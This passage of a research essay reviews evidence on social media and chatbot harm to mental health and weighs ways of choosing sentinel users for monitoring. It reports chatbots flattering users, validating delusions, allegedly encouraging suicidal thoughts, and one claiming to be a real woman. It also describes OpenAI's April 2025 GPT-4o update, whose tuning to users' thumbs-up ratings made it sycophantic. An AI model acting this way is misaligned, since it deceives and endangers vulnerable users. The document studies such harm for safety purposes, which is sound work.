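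Some researchers find the small average effects reassuring. The psychologist Candice Odgers told Michigan Public (2021) that the results of decades of large studies of young people and media are "mostly null". *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* (2024) argues that heavy users differ from light users to begin with, and that the link between use and unhappiness vanishes when researchers compare the same person at different times.

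Others think that averages hide a badly affected minority. An average loss of 0.04 standard deviations could mean that everyone is very slightly worse off, or that one person in ten loses 0.4 and nobody else loses anything. A loss of 0.4 is serious, since the average psychological treatment improves well-being by only 0.27, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, similarly conceded to the Journal that some of the issues "aren't necessarily widespread, but their impact on people may be huge".

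Even a tiny loss of well-being is harmful when it is spread evenly. Suppose well-being follows a bell curve and the unhappiest 5% of people need help. If everyone became 0.04 standard deviations unhappier, about 5.4% would need help, or about 4,000 more people in every million.

Researchers have to follow individuals to find out whether social media harms some people more than others. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 Dutch pupils aged 14 and 15 how happy they felt and what social media they had just used, six times a day for a week. The 2,155 answers showed no link between the two on average. But 46% of the pupils felt better after passive use (looking at other people's posts and messages), 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

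This is good evidence that teenagers can be affected differently even when the average effect is zero, though 10% of 63 is only about six teenagers. Each teenager answered about 35 times, so the individual estimates are rough. The group was also fairly happy, and Beyens and colleagues acknowledge that a more vulnerable sample might show a different pattern.

The same Amsterdam group got a much more negative result in 2023. van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, collected 44,211 daily diaries from 479 teenagers over 100 days. This time, 64.3% tended to be less happy on days when they used social media more, and only 11.3% tended to be happier. The average effect was still small, but it appeared when each teenager's days were compared with their other days, which contradicts *Ten Myths*.

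We can't tell from the two Dutch studies whether harm spread from a few teenagers to most of them, as a sentinel programme would expect. The first study found harm in a tenth of teenagers, and the second, a few years later, found it in most, but the second study used different teenagers and a different threshold. In the first, a correlation had to be stronger than 0.10 to count as an effect, while in the second an effect only had to exceed 0.05. The second study also included TikTok, which had some of the worst results, whereas the first relied heavily on WhatsApp, which had no overall effect on happiness in the second.

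### Whether anyone can pick out the susceptible users

A badly harmed minority can serve as a sentinel group only if someone can identify it. Age and sex are the easiest markers to use, and *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) found some support for them. In British surveys of 84,011 people aged 10 to 80, the link between heavy social media use and low life satisfaction was strongest among younger adolescents. The study also followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21 from year to year to see what happened when someone's use rose above their usual level.

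Higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. At most other ages, use did not predict later satisfaction. The effects were small. If a 12-year-old girl's use was one step higher than expected on a five-step scale (for example, one to three hours a day instead of less than an hour), her satisfaction a year later was about 0.14 points lower than expected on a seven-point scale.

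Girls reach their sensitive age earlier than boys, but a harmful new feature would reach 12-year-old girls and 15-year-old boys on the same day, so harm to the girls wouldn't serve as an early warning for the boys.

In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 standard deviations. The estimated effects for older women and for men were less than half as large and not clearly different from zero. On Facebook, people over 35 benefited more than younger people. A watch list for one platform might therefore miss the people most affected by another, even when the same company owns both. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, and the differences are only borderline significant, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test.

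The experiment also found that people who were less happy at the start did not gain significantly more or less from leaving than happier people. This weakens the case for choosing sentinels by their poor mental health. But an earlier, smaller Facebook experiment by some of the same researchers had found that unhappier people gained more, so the question is still open. We can't infer much from either result about teenagers or people with a serious illness. The 2020 experiment took only adults, and fewer than 1% of those invited completed it.

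Van der Wal and colleagues looked at other markers, but could not reliably tell the badly affected teenagers from the rest by age, gender or how clear a sense of themselves they had. Susceptibility may also change over time. *Changing or stable?* (2024) compared two three-week studies of the same adolescents, done six months apart with a COVID-19 lockdown in between, and found that the effect of social media had changed for about half to two-thirds of them.

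### When the unhappiness comes first

Heavy users of social media might be unhappy because unhappy people use it more, which is called reverse causation. A lonely teenager may scroll for hours because they have nobody to meet, and would have been lonely without social media. If so, a new app that attracts lonely people will have unusually unhappy users from its first week without harming any of them, and a monitoring programme will raise a false alarm.

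Following the same people over time can show whether lower well-being or heavier social media use comes first. Orben and colleagues found that lower life satisfaction very weakly predicted more social media use a year later, at all ages. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,876 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. From the second year on, children who used social media more than usual for them had more depressive symptoms a year later. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use.

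That counts against reverse causation as the full explanation, but it isn't decisive. Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian study that found no link in either direction. Yearly surveys would also miss cases where someone in a bad mood turns to their phone that same evening. In Van der Wal's diaries, teenagers reported each day's mood and social media use together, so a miserable day may have caused the scrolling. Something else, such as bullying at school, could cause both.

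An experiment avoids the problem because researchers choose at random who leaves the platform. Allcott and colleagues can therefore conclude that Instagram and Facebook made their volunteers slightly less happy on average. Reverse causation and harm can also occur together. If unhappy teenagers use Instagram more and the extra use makes them unhappier, the teenagers least able to bear the exposure get the most of it.

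### Who came to harm first

Facebook's 2019 surveys cannot show whether susceptible users were harmed before others, for example whether vulnerable girls were harmed in 2012 and everyone else in 2015. They were run nine years after Instagram launched, included only people who already used it, and measured them only once.

Research on Facebook's launch comes closer. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that Facebook worsened students' mental health as it spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Students were among the first people harmed, but Facebook at first admitted only students, so they may have been no more vulnerable than anyone else.

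There is also a little evidence on whether harm in one group predicted harm in others. In late 2019 Facebook's slides pointed to harm among teenage girls, and a year later an experiment found that women aged 18 to 24 benefited most from leaving Instagram. The girls' survey answers would probably have been a good warning about slightly older women, though the survey asked about body image and the experiment about mood. The experiment gave little reason to extend that warning to all users, because it found no clear effect of Instagram on anyone else.

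Facebook had a signal by 2019. Unlike outside researchers, it also had a record of what each teenager saw and could survey the same teenagers again. If it had repeated the survey every few months with both contented and struggling teenagers, it would have learned whether trouble appeared in one group before the other.

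## Who has been harmed by chatbots, and when

Chatbot companies could run the kind of repeated survey that Facebook never ran. For now, the public evidence consists of press reports, lawsuits, hospital notes, user surveys and OpenAI's count of users in distress. Few of the people who gathered it set out to learn who was harmed first.

### Incidents from 2021 to 2026

The table lists some of the best-known cases by date. Where it mentions a lawsuit, it gives the family's allegation, not a court's finding.

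| Date | Person and product | What happened | Vulnerability known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, Replika | Entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, meaning to kill the Queen, after confiding in a chatbot companion | Loneliness and depression; a judge later found that he had become psychotic |
| March 2023 | Belgian man in his thirties, Chai | Died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot | Extreme anxiety about climate change, according to his widow |
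| February 2024 | Boy of 14 in Florida, Character.AI | Died by suicide; his mother's lawsuit alleges an intense attachment to a chatbot and growing isolation | Mild Asperger's syndrome, but no serious mental health problems, according to his mother |
| March 2025 | Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, Meta's chatbot | Died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was a real woman | Episodes of confusion since early that year |
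| April 2025 | Adam Raine, 16, ChatGPT | Died by suicide; his parents' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them | Years of suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, according to OpenAI |
| April 2025 | American man of 35, ChatGPT | Died in a confrontation with police, believing that OpenAI had killed a conscious being he knew through the chatbot | Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder |
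| Reported June 2025 | Eugene Torres, ChatGPT | Came to believe that he lived in a simulated reality; survived | No relevant history |
| February 2026 | Woman of 31 in Seattle, ChatGPT | Died from a seizure; her parents' lawsuit concerns ChatGPT's advice to cut down her medication | Already on prescribed medication |

Only the 35-year-old had a reported diagnosis of a psychotic illness beforehand. A psychiatric watch list would probably not have included a confused man of 76, and it could not have included Torres. In its introduction to the New York Times report on him, Longreads (2025) notes that he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. Neither did Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a great mathematical discovery.

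The histories in the lawsuits are disputed. A company being sued has a reason to stress that the person who died was already ill, and the family has a reason to play that down. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help.

The order of cases in the table is weak evidence of who is harmed first. The early cases involve Replika, Chai and Character.AI, which offer companionship and so presumably attract lonely people. ChatGPT, which all kinds of people use, appears only in 2025. The early victims may look more vulnerable simply because of who used those products.

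The dates can also be misleading. The AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users*, a page of such cases, dates the death of Sophie Rottenberg to 18 August 2025. The Times published an essay by her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, on that day, but Rottenberg had died earlier that year. Reports of harm also began well before newspapers covered them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, has been hearing from chatbot users, and especially from their relatives, since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

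### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, then withdrew the change a few days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT the previous May and had updated it several times since. It trained the model to give replies that scored well on several measures, and for the April update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

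Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with other users'. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the staff's unease, and released the model.

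The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about the episode. Its account, summarised in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, describes a firmer objection from staff. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model, but managers overruled them because the A/B test showed that users kept coming back.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledged that the withdrawn model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive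 actions.

The Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human and was revealing the secrets of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* recounts that others wrote to Kashmir Hill, a Times reporter, sometimes because ChatGPT had recommended her as "empathetic" and "grounded". The psychiatric histories of the people who wrote to OpenAI are unknown, so it is unclear from their emails whether susceptible users were affected first. But the emails came before the April update, so some people were already having these conversations with earlier versions. Raine also died two weeks before the update.

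An A/B test, like a drug trial, can easily miss a rare harm. If 10,000 people try an update that seriously harms one user in 10,000, the one expected victim barely affects the average. Worse, a person whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may well give it a thumbs-up and come back. Ratings from the users most susceptible to sycophancy can therefore make a harmful update look good, and the people running a programme that tracked those users' satisfaction would have been reassured.

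OpenAI withdrew the update because of the model's behaviour, which many users and staff could see within three days without waiting for the most vulnerable users to fall ill.

### What clinicians wrote down

Psychiatrists see only people who reach their clinics, but they can tell a delusion from an odd opinion. In January 2026 the Times reported on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. These were overwhelmingly negative, though some clinicians also described benefits, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). One forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento counted two cases among the roughly 30 people she had evaluated in the past year. Clinicians with a striking case have more reason to answer a reporter than those without one, and people who see a forensic psychiatrist are an unusual group. The survey is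 good evidence that many clinicians are worried, but it doesn't reliably measure how many patients are affected.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had also noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, which prompted them to search the hospital's records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues searched for AI-related words in notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 about 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two of the researchers then read the notes.

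Of the remaining 73 patients, the researchers classed 28 as cases of AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes.

In the AI psychosis group, 17 of 28 patients (60.7%) were in a first episode, compared with only 3 of the 17 ordinary users. Of the 28, 25 (89.3%) had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had that history too. Unless the records count drugs prescribed for the episode itself, doctors had already treated most of the first-episode patients for something else, such as depression.

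A first episode here means the first time someone came to psychiatrists with psychotic symptoms, though the symptoms may have begun earlier. The raters judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3 of the 28 cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old patient with no psychiatric history except social anxiety, who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He seems to have started spending evenings alone with a chatbot later, when six weeks of medication had brought little improvement. He would count as a first-episode patient, but his psychosis apparently came before his heavy chatbot use.

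The high share of first episodes at Vanderbilt suggests that people are especially vulnerable in the early phase of psychosis, as Bergson and colleagues propose. But doctors probably also ask new patients more about recent habits than they ask patients they have known for years. The records contain only what clinicians at one hospital thought to ask and write down.

The timing of the cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a period that makes up 57% of the study's timespan. By then, many more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem.

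*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes in detail a similar search by Østergaard's group at Aarhus, in Denmark. The group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers judged that a chatbot might have harmed 38 of these patients. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Six had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders, which some had reinforced by using the chatbot to count calories. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for company or to understand their symptoms.

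In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 "only the tip of the iceberg" because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. There probably are more cases, but some of the 38 might have got worse without a chatbot, and the researchers stress that they haven't shown that chatbots caused the harm. Mentions of harmful use rose over the period, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

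The Danish study included only psychiatric patients, so it could not have detected harm to people with no history of mental illness, such as Torres.

### What users and their relatives reported

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collects accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians read each account and found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102. In about half of these, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide.

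Previous mental illness appeared in 32.4% of the reports, and previous psychosis in 5.9%. These figures are misleading as evidence that most victims had no history, because 90 of the reports came from relatives, partners, friends and others, whose form didn't ask about previous diagnoses. Only 8.9% of these second-hand reports mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 54.7% of the 95 first-hand ones. For psychotic disorders, the shares were 3.3% and 8.4%. The first-hand figures are better evidence, since a mother who wrote nothing about her son's history may not have known it, or may have thought it irrelevant.

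First-hand reports have their own bias. People having a delusion seldom think anything is wrong with them, so they are unlikely to fill in a form about harm. Clinicians noted this lack of insight in 60.0% of second-hand reports and 22.1% of first-hand ones. The people who reported for themselves may therefore have been less ill, or further into recovery. People who already had a psychiatrist may also have recognised what had happened sooner, in which case 54.7% is too high for victims in general.

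Isolation appeared in 84.4% of second-hand reports and 30.5% of first-hand ones. Relatives can easily notice when someone withdraws, but their form also asked about isolation directly. Relatives were also more likely to describe what looked like a first mental illness (58.9% against 31.6%). That judgement is uncertain, because a relative may not know about an earlier illness, and the clinicians reading the accounts often disagreed about it and needed a third to decide.

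Most of the reported harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that this timing fits the sycophantic update, but also the general growth in chatbot use. They rightly describe their findings as preliminary signal detection, since people who came to no harm had no reason to fill in the form.

### An estimate from friends and family

Another approach is to ask many people whether they know anyone affected. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander surveyed his readers for *In Search Of AI Psychosis* without telling them the subject in advance. Of the 4,156 who replied, 1.7% said that someone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander defined "close" as the reader, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends, and assumed this came to 150 people per reader. That makes 77 cases among 623,400 people,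 or about one in 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

The method sounds far-fetched, so Alexander checked it by also asking about identical twins and people called Michael. The answers implied that 0.3% of people had an identical twin and 1.2% were called Michael, close to the true figures of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but unlike a friend's name, a friend's psychosis or earlier psychiatric history may be a secret.

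Alexander could classify 60 of the cases. In 19, the person already had a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Another 19 had a major risk factor, such as a drug habit that can induce psychosis or an obsession with conspiracy theories. The other 22 had no known risk factor. Of these, 16 had only acquired strange ideas, and six had become fully psychotic. Counting only those six gives Alexander's strict estimate of one person in 100,000 a year.

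Neither figure measures the excess rate, because the loose estimate includes people with schizophrenia who might have relapsed anyway, while the strict one by definition excludes every susceptible person, including any whom a chatbot made ill. Alexander's numbers are useful as the order-of-magnitude estimates he presents them as.

### OpenAI's count of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from users' conversations that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The first two shares came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week at the time, according to the Australian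 Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. Bergson and colleagues were still citing the psychosis figure a year later.

These estimates include distress from any cause. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, or 0.33%. If people with schizophrenia use ChatGPT like everyone else, some will show signs of psychosis in their messages every week even if ChatGPT harms nobody. A man who was already ill may tell ChatGPT that his neighbours are poisoning him. The 0.07% includes him whether the reply calms him, agitates him or makes no difference.

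Some of the people counted may not be ill at all. OpenAI warns that, to detect a useful share of such rare conversations, it has to tolerate false alarms. Suppose that 2 users in every 10,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system detects both but also wrongly flags 5 of the other 9,998. It will report 7 in 10,000, which is 0.07%, and five of the seven will be mistakes. (These numbers are invented; OpenAI did not publish its error rate.)

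ChatGPT's replies to people in distress bear more directly on harm. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated grader scored its updated GPT-5 model at 92% compliance with the desired behaviour, up from 27% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI also estimated that undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations with real users had fallen by 65%, but without the starting rate nobody can work out how many people still received one.

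Bergson and colleagues' figure, 28 of 215,712 patients or 0.013%, does not match OpenAI's 0.07%, although they write that it "converges with" it. OpenAI's figure is five times as large, and the two measure different things in different populations. The Vanderbilt patients had all sought mental health care, and some may never have used a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues counted those whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, according to a clinician's notes, while OpenAI estimated the share of people using ChatGPT in a given week whose messages looked worrying.

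Vanderbilt's figure is also a total for 176 weeks, while OpenAI's is for a single week. Over 176 weeks, OpenAI's figure would stay at 0.07% of a constant group of users if the same people showed signs every week, and would rise to about 12% if different people did so each week.

The Danish study's 38 patients out of nearly 54,000 also come to 0.07%, but this isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's figure because it includes people with eating disorders and covers almost three years. The study's 11 patients with delusions come to 0.02%, reasonably close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. That comparison is fairer because both studies searched psychiatric records for a similar problem over about three years. Even so, both figures depend on how often doctors mention chatbots in their notes.

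### Whom a list of known patients would miss

Some people seem to be more susceptible to chatbot harm than others. Eight of the 95 first-hand Human Line reports came from people with a psychotic disorder. If 1% of chatbot users have such a disorder, people with one reported harm at about nine times the rate of other users. Nearly a third of the people in Alexander's 60 cases had an earlier psychotic or bipolar diagnosis. Some of this reflects the background rate, but it would be surprising if that explained all of it, given transcripts like Ms. A's.

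A programme that watched only people with a known psychotic illness would still miss most of those affected.

| Source | Affected people | Known psychotic illness beforehand | On a broader list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 | At most 11 (39%) | 25 (89%) with a history of psychiatric medication |
| Morrin and colleagues, first-hand reports | 95 | 8 (8%) | 52 (55%) with any psychiatric diagnosis |
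| *In Search Of AI Psychosis* | 60 | 19 (32%), including bipolar disorder | 38 (63%) with a diagnosis or major risk factor |

The percentages differ so much partly because they come from different groups of people. Vanderbilt's patients were all in psychiatric care, which makes a history of medication likely, and some of Alexander's respondents may not have known about a friend's diagnosis. The broader lists do better, but they include traits that hospitals don't keep a register of, such as an obsession with conspiracy theories.

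The column for known psychotic illness also shows the chance that the first person harmed had a known psychotic illness, because in the first-case formula a group's chance of including the first case equals its share of all cases. On the Human Line figures, that chance is about one in twelve.

That is a calculation, though, and nobody has observed the order. The Human Line reports give a date of onset in 86 cases, but only 33 of those are first-hand, and the form for the rest didn't ask about diagnoses. Vanderbilt's notes record when a clinician wrote about the chatbot, which may be months after the trouble started.

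## Choosing whom to watch

A monitoring programme could choose its sentinel group by a lasting trait such as age or diagnosis, a passing state such as grief or lack of sleep, exposure to the chatbot, or the type of conversation people have with it. It doesn't have to choose from a list of known patients.

### Lasting traits

Age and diagnosis change slowly, so a programme can draw up its list of people to watch before a new model comes out. A company can get users' ages from account details or an age check, and clinics can recruit patients whose diagnoses they already know.

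Selecting users by diagnosis misses people who have never seen a psychiatrist, including many in a first episode of psychosis. It also includes people in no particular danger. Palk, Bitta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* that many people with schizophrenia do as well as anyone else on tests of their ability to consent to research. Age is an even cruder criterion, because a list of under-18s would include millions of happy teenagers and miss any 14-year-old who gave a false date of birth.

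The users' diagnosis also has to match the harm being watched for. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users, which are language models playing people with set profiles. A chatbot may harm a user prone to psychosis by reinforcing strange beliefs, while an insecurely attached user may come to depend on it. Some Grok models behaved much more dangerously than other chatbots towards simulated users with a mania profile. A panel made up only of patients with schizophrenia might never have revealed this.

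The best reason to watch people with a diagnosis is that some may understand a reply differently from everyone else. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) calls this the atypicality problem. A language model tends to produce the reply that best fits the patterns in its training text, and that reply usually suits most readers. For example, someone might write that a cartel is after them and ask what to do. Advice to call the police or go into hiding is sensible if the threat is real, but it can strengthen the delusion of a person with untreated paranoid schizophrenia.

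Better fact-checking wouldn't solve this, according to Garcia and colleagues. A chatbot can't determine from one message whether the cartel exists. Even if it correctly identified the belief as false, it would have to choose between challenging it, acknowledging how much it matters to the patient and gently changing the subject, and the right choice varies between patients.

A panel of patients could uncover harm that nobody else would notice, because staff who read the transcript might see nothing wrong with the AI's advice. But harm that depends on an unusual reading of the advice is poor evidence of harm to other users.

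### Vulnerability as layers

Research ethics committees have argued for decades about whom to treat as vulnerable. The Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement of research ethics, treats vulnerability as a fixed attribute of certain groups, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The bioethicist Florencia Luna rejects such classifications in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (2019) and describes vulnerability as layers that circumstances can add or remove. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* recounts Luna's example of a woman who is vulnerable because she lives in a country that limits women's reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman. She is more vulnerable if she is also poor and illiterate.

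Palk and colleagues describe how a committee would apply this by listing the layers and ranking them by how severe and how likely the harm from each could be. A layer does harm only when something triggers it. A person with a mental illness may suffer badly where people stigmatize it but hardly at all elsewhere. The committee gives priority to layers that create further layers. For example, a student with an undiagnosed disorder may fail her courses and have to leave university, which worsens her symptoms and leaves her isolated.

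Measures meant to help people can make some of them more vulnerable. Tran, Duwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 93 people in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam for *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19*, and found that strict public health measures could worsen old vulnerabilities or create new ones. A chatbot update could also create vulnerabilities in users who had been fine with the previous version.

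Layers fit Ms. A's case better than a fixed list. ChatGPT's encouraging replies may have been the trigger, and a few nights' sleep would have removed one layer. But layers are harder to monitor, because somebody has to notice each time one appears.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, apply Luna's idea to chatbots. They argue that no list of vulnerable groups can be complete, and that a person can become vulnerable within months, after a divorce or a lost job. They would use group membership only to set a starting level of protection, then adjust it based on the conversation. Children need that starting level most, because a chatbot may shape what a child expects from relationships without any sign in the conversation, and the child's age may be the only clue to the risk.

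### Passing states

A programme could ask volunteers every few days how they had slept and whether they had recently lost someone. It could also look for people who start using a chatbot through the night. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask whether a patient's chatbot use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress.

The surveys have to be frequent, because Ms. A went from asking about her brother to being admitted to hospital within days. Early psychosis is especially hard to catch with surveys, since people seldom recognise it in themselves, and clinics see them only once they are ill. Selecting people by night-time use wrongly includes shift workers and parents of newborns, and selecting by bereavement includes mostly people who are in no danger of losing touch with reality.

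People constantly move in and out of a group such as the sleepless, so it makes sense to compare each person's sleepless weeks with their ordinary weeks. That would also remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a psychiatric history.

### Exposure

People can give early warning because a harm reaches them sooner, even if they are no weaker than anyone else. In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) showed this with influenza at Harvard in autumn 2009. They followed 319 randomly chosen undergraduates and 425 friends named by members of that group.

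People named as friends tend to be unusually well connected, because ten people can name someone with ten friends but only two can name someone with two. If people have m friends on average, with variance v (a measure of how much that number differs between people), their friends have m + v/m on average. For instance, if half the students have two friends and half have ten, the average student has six but the average friend has 8.7. An infection that spreads from person to person should therefore reach the friends earlier.

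The epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends when measured by diagnoses at the university health service (margin of error 9.9 to 16.6 days), but only 3.2 days earlier when measured by symptoms that students reported themselves. The proportions of the two groups that had caught influenza diverged and then converged, so the friends fell ill sooner but were not much more likely to fall ill. The researchers could have detected the friends' lead from the diagnoses available by day 16, which was 46 days before the peak.

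Chatbot harm mostly doesn't spread from one user to another, so early adopters are a more obvious group to watch than well-connected people. A company can create a fair sample of early adopters by giving an update first to a few randomly chosen users rather than to volunteers, who may be unusually keen on chatbots. The warning can't be longer than the gap before everyone else gets the update. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 went from its first users to all of them in about a day.

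Heavy users could give a longer warning. Suppose it takes 60 hours of flattering conversation to harm someone. A person who talks to the chatbot for four hours a day would be harmed after 15 days, and a person who talks for half an hour a day after 120, so the heavy user gives 15 weeks' notice. But if the harm comes from spending four hours with a chatbot in a single day, the light user will never be harmed, so harm to the heavy user wouldn't be an early warning.

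Companies already record hours and messages, so they can easily measure exposure, at least roughly. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how that changes over time, may indicate dependence better than the length of their sessions. The kind of chatbot also matters. In an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), one group talked to an AI that sought a relationship with them and another to an AI that avoided one. Compared with the second group, the first had about one more person in every 23 who came to want the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations were also emotional, the difference was one in every 11.

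A list of heavy users misses people who are harmed by very little exposure and those who divide their time between several apps. It also wrongly includes programmers who use a chatbot all day for work and people who simply enjoy its company. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that did not find good evidence that people's bonds with chatbots and robots amount to an addiction.

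Heavy users of companion chatbots may also be more susceptible than average. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, for *I am here for you* and showed them two conversations in random order. In both, a chatbot comforts a pupil whose classmates have ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot speaks as a friend would and promises always to be there. The "transparent" one is also kind but mentions that AI has no feelings. The conversations were almost the same length and offered similar advice.

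Of the 253 children who gave a usable preference, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one, and 19.4% thought them equally good. A larger share of parents (28.8%) wanted the transparent one for their child. Children who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent one. Their anxiety scores averaged 51.3, compared with 44.9 for the children who preferred the transparent one, on a scale with a norm of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the two groups.

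The children who most need company may therefore be drawn to the chatbots most likely to make them dependent. The evidence is indirect because the children only read conversations, and a single survey can't show whether anxiety came before the preference. Those who preferred the relational chatbot also had close to normal anxiety, while the other group, only about 35 children, was unusually calm. Since two-thirds of the children liked the relational chatbot best, that preference would do little to narrow down whom to watch.

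Adults show a similar overlap between distress and use. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for help with their mental health, and almost half of users in severe distress have done so (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*).

### The type of conversation

A programme can also monitor conversations without first selecting users. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Risky conversations were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health, and the risk mostly rose with the user's vulnerability. A monitoring team that sampled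 these subjects would have much less to read.

Xu and colleagues suggest looking for users who ask the chatbot to confirm a suspicion, or who are distressed when it is unavailable. This can find vulnerable people whom nobody has already identified, but it would also wrongly include a novelist working on a paranoid character, or a woman asking for advice about her brother's delusions.

It also misses harm that begins with a harmless subject. Olisaeloka and colleagues recount how Allan Brooks's three weeks of mathematical delusion began when he used ChatGPT for his son's assignment. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a decline over several conversations. They also measured mainly the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom includes what the user did next.

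### An example: monitoring a companion app

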